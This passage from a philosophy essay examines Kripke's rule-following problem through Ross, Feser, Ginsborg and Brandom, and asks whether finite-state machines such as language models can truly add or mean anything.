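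It is also unclear what having this further fact would involve. Suppose a speaker accepts the rule for addition. To apply it to 68 and 57, she seems to need to infer what it requires in this case. But inferring is itself following a rule, so she would need another inference to apply that one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this regress as a problem that Boghossian later raised for anyone who takes meaning to be irreducible. Miller answers that a person who has been through the right training applies the rule directly, without a further inference. By training he means learning to take part in a practice of following rules. He doesn't think philosophers can explain this in other terms, so his answer leaves open whether adjusting a network's weights could count as such training.

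### Ross and Feser on determinate thought

The philosopher James Ross drew a more radical conclusion from Kripke's example. Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, argues as follows:

1. Some thinking has one definite form, such as adding, to the exclusion of every incompatible form.
2. No physical process has a form as definite as that.
3. So some thinking is not wholly physical.

Ross supports the first premise with an example from logic. Someone who reasons "if p then q; p; therefore q" uses a form that never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Ross thinks this must be a feature of the single piece of reasoning she has just done. If her thought were indeterminate between this form and another that sometimes leads from truth to falsehood, he argues, there would be no real difference between valid and invalid reasoning. He applies the same point to arithmetic: someone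 who adds 11 and 11 is doing something that would have given 44 if she had been adding 22 and 22 and had made no mistake.

Ross bases the second premise on Kripke and Goodman. Whatever a machine does will also fit a function that matches addition for 10^40 years and then gives one more than the sum. Kripke's skeptic concludes that there is no fact about whether the machine adds. Ross concludes instead that it doesn't add, because a process that is indeterminate between two incompatible functions carries out neither. He says a machine adds "the way puppets walk". It can still be useful, just as a flight simulator can train a pilot even though nobody in it is flying.

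Ross's argument doesn't depend on the machine's size, because he says length is external to the form of thinking. He can't follow an argument whose premises are too long to remember, but he considers this no more important than his inability to reason in Portuguese. Even infinitely many correct answers wouldn't settle which function the machine computes, because two functions can agree on all even numbers and differ on odd ones. By his argument, a transformer with an unlimited context window would be no closer to adding than one with a window of three tokens.

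*Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (Feser, 2013) defends the argument against objections from Peter Dillard, Robert Pasnau, Brian Leftow and Paul Churchland. In his earlier discussion of Kripke, Feser considers what might settle which program a brain runs. If God had programmed it, he says, the meaning of our thoughts would lie in God's mind and not in ours. Following Buechner, he adds that natural selection can't favor either of two programs that are equally good for survival. A purpose built into nature might settle the matter, but Feser points out that materialists can't accept such purposes without giving up their conception of matter.

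The first premise is open to doubt. Suppose that a speaker's reasoning is indeterminate only between the valid form and rivals that differ from it for premises too long for anyone to think. Every argument she goes through is then valid on all the remaining interpretations and will never lead her from truth to falsehood. Ross would say that this isn't enough, because the form of valid reasoning has to cover every possible case. But the skeptic denies that anybody's thinking does this. Ross replies mainly that we are certain it does and would lose a great deal by denying it. We would, but the skeptic has already allowed the speaker to consult everything she can find in her own mind, and he asks what she finds there that excludes quus.

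But if both premises are true, they show that physical processes are not enough for adding, whether in a machine or a brain. Ross denies that the machine adds because he considers it beyond doubt that its processes are entirely physical. That is reasonable to believe about a calculator, but his argument doesn't establish it. The argument implies that a person's adding involves something more than physical processes, but it doesn't explain why this should accompany brains and never computers. An Aristotelian might say that living things have purposes of their own, while machines have only the purposes that people give them. This would separate people from machines, but it is a further claim about nature that the quus example doesn't support.

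### Ginsborg on what seems appropriate

Ginsborg looks for a position between dispositionalism and the view that meaning is irreducible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks that a speaker means something by a word if she is disposed to apply it in certain circumstances and takes these applications to be appropriate. A child who says "125" can take her answer to be appropriate without first knowing a rule that makes it correct. This attitude is primitive, meaning that it doesn't depend on grasping any standard, and Ginsborg uses it to explain how meaning can be normative.

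A thermostat presumably doesn't take its responses to be appropriate, so Ginsborg's account separates people from at least some machines. It is less clear whether the account excludes language models. A model can respond "Yes, that's right" when a user asks about its answer, but this is just another output, and a person can also say these words without meaning them. Ginsborg starts from the idea of goal-directed human activity, which excludes models by definition if the word "human" is essential. Otherwise, we have to find out whether a model takes its responses to be appropriate, and Ginsborg gives us little idea of what to look for because she treats this attitude as primitive.

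Her account also faces the finitude problem. She counts as correct the applications a speaker is disposed to regard as appropriate. But a speaker who can't take in two enormous numbers has no disposition to regard any answer to their sum as appropriate or inappropriate. A related objection in the encyclopedia is that the answers a speaker ought to give, in this primitive sense, still fit more than one interpretation. So even if people have this attitude and models lack it, it doesn't determine that people mean plus.

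The encyclopedia compares Ginsborg's view with Robert Brandom's, which explains meaning by the commitments that speakers attribute to one another. Brandom takes the norms to be social, while Ginsborg takes them to be natural. His approach seems more open to the idea that a machine could mean something by its words, because people could treat a model as committed to its answers, for instance by demanding that it withdraw "115" when it has also accepted that 68 + 57 is 125. Whether people are right to treat it this way is a further question.

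### Finite-state machines and minds

Someone might still argue that a language model has no mind because it is a finite-state machine. A transformer with a fixed window and fixed precision can be in only finitely many states, and no finite-state machine can multiply every pair of numbers. People understand multiplication, which covers every pair, so on this argument they have something no finite-state machine could have.

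This confuses two meanings of "people can multiply any two numbers." People couldn't produce every product, because nobody lives long enough. They may understand a rule that covers every pair, but the theorem about finite-state machines doesn't show that such a machine can't, because it concerns only which outputs the machine can produce.

People may well be finite-state machines too. A brain's activity can vary continuously, but noise limits how many of its states can make a reliable difference to what it does. In a footnote, Ross mentions the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, who argued that if the mind is a computer in the brain, its understanding must be limited, because a physical object can't be in infinitely many states. A critic who thinks that finitely many states rule out a mind has to accept that people have no minds or deny that people are finite in this way. Ross could deny that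 people are finite in this way, since he thinks that some of our thinking is not wholly physical. But he says that he makes no claim in his argument about how many states we can be in. He would also deny that a machine with infinitely many states could think, so the number of states isn't his reason for denying that language models think.

A network's design can still tell us some of its limits before anyone trains it. Millière and Buckner mention mathematical results showing that transformers cannot solve certain problems unless engineers change the design or the way the model produces its answers. But they warn against the "redescription fallacy", the inference that because developers first trained a language model to predict tokens, it can do nothing else. It is a similar mistake to infer that a system has no mind because a table of states describes everything it does, since a sufficiently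 large table might also describe everything a person does.

Blockhead, an imaginary machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981, holds an intelligent conversation by looking up each reply in a database of every possible exchange. Most people agree that Blockhead is not intelligent, but that is because it only looks up stored replies. A person whose conversations fitted the same database would still be intelligent.

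A language model has to use the same parts to answer many different inputs, unlike Blockhead, which stores a separate answer to each. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights can store 1.6 × 10^13 bits, far too few for a separate answer to each of the roughly 10^5,000,000 inputs that fit in a million-token window. Millière and Buckner also cite evidence that language models produce text absent from their training data and can memorize only a limited amount.

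A critic who wants to deny that a model has a mind can examine how its parts work. For example, Qwen3-32B gave correct sums after writing down faulty steps, and some models seem to add with a collection of heuristics. This evidence concerns how particular models are organized, so it may not apply to later models, even though they will also have finitely many states.
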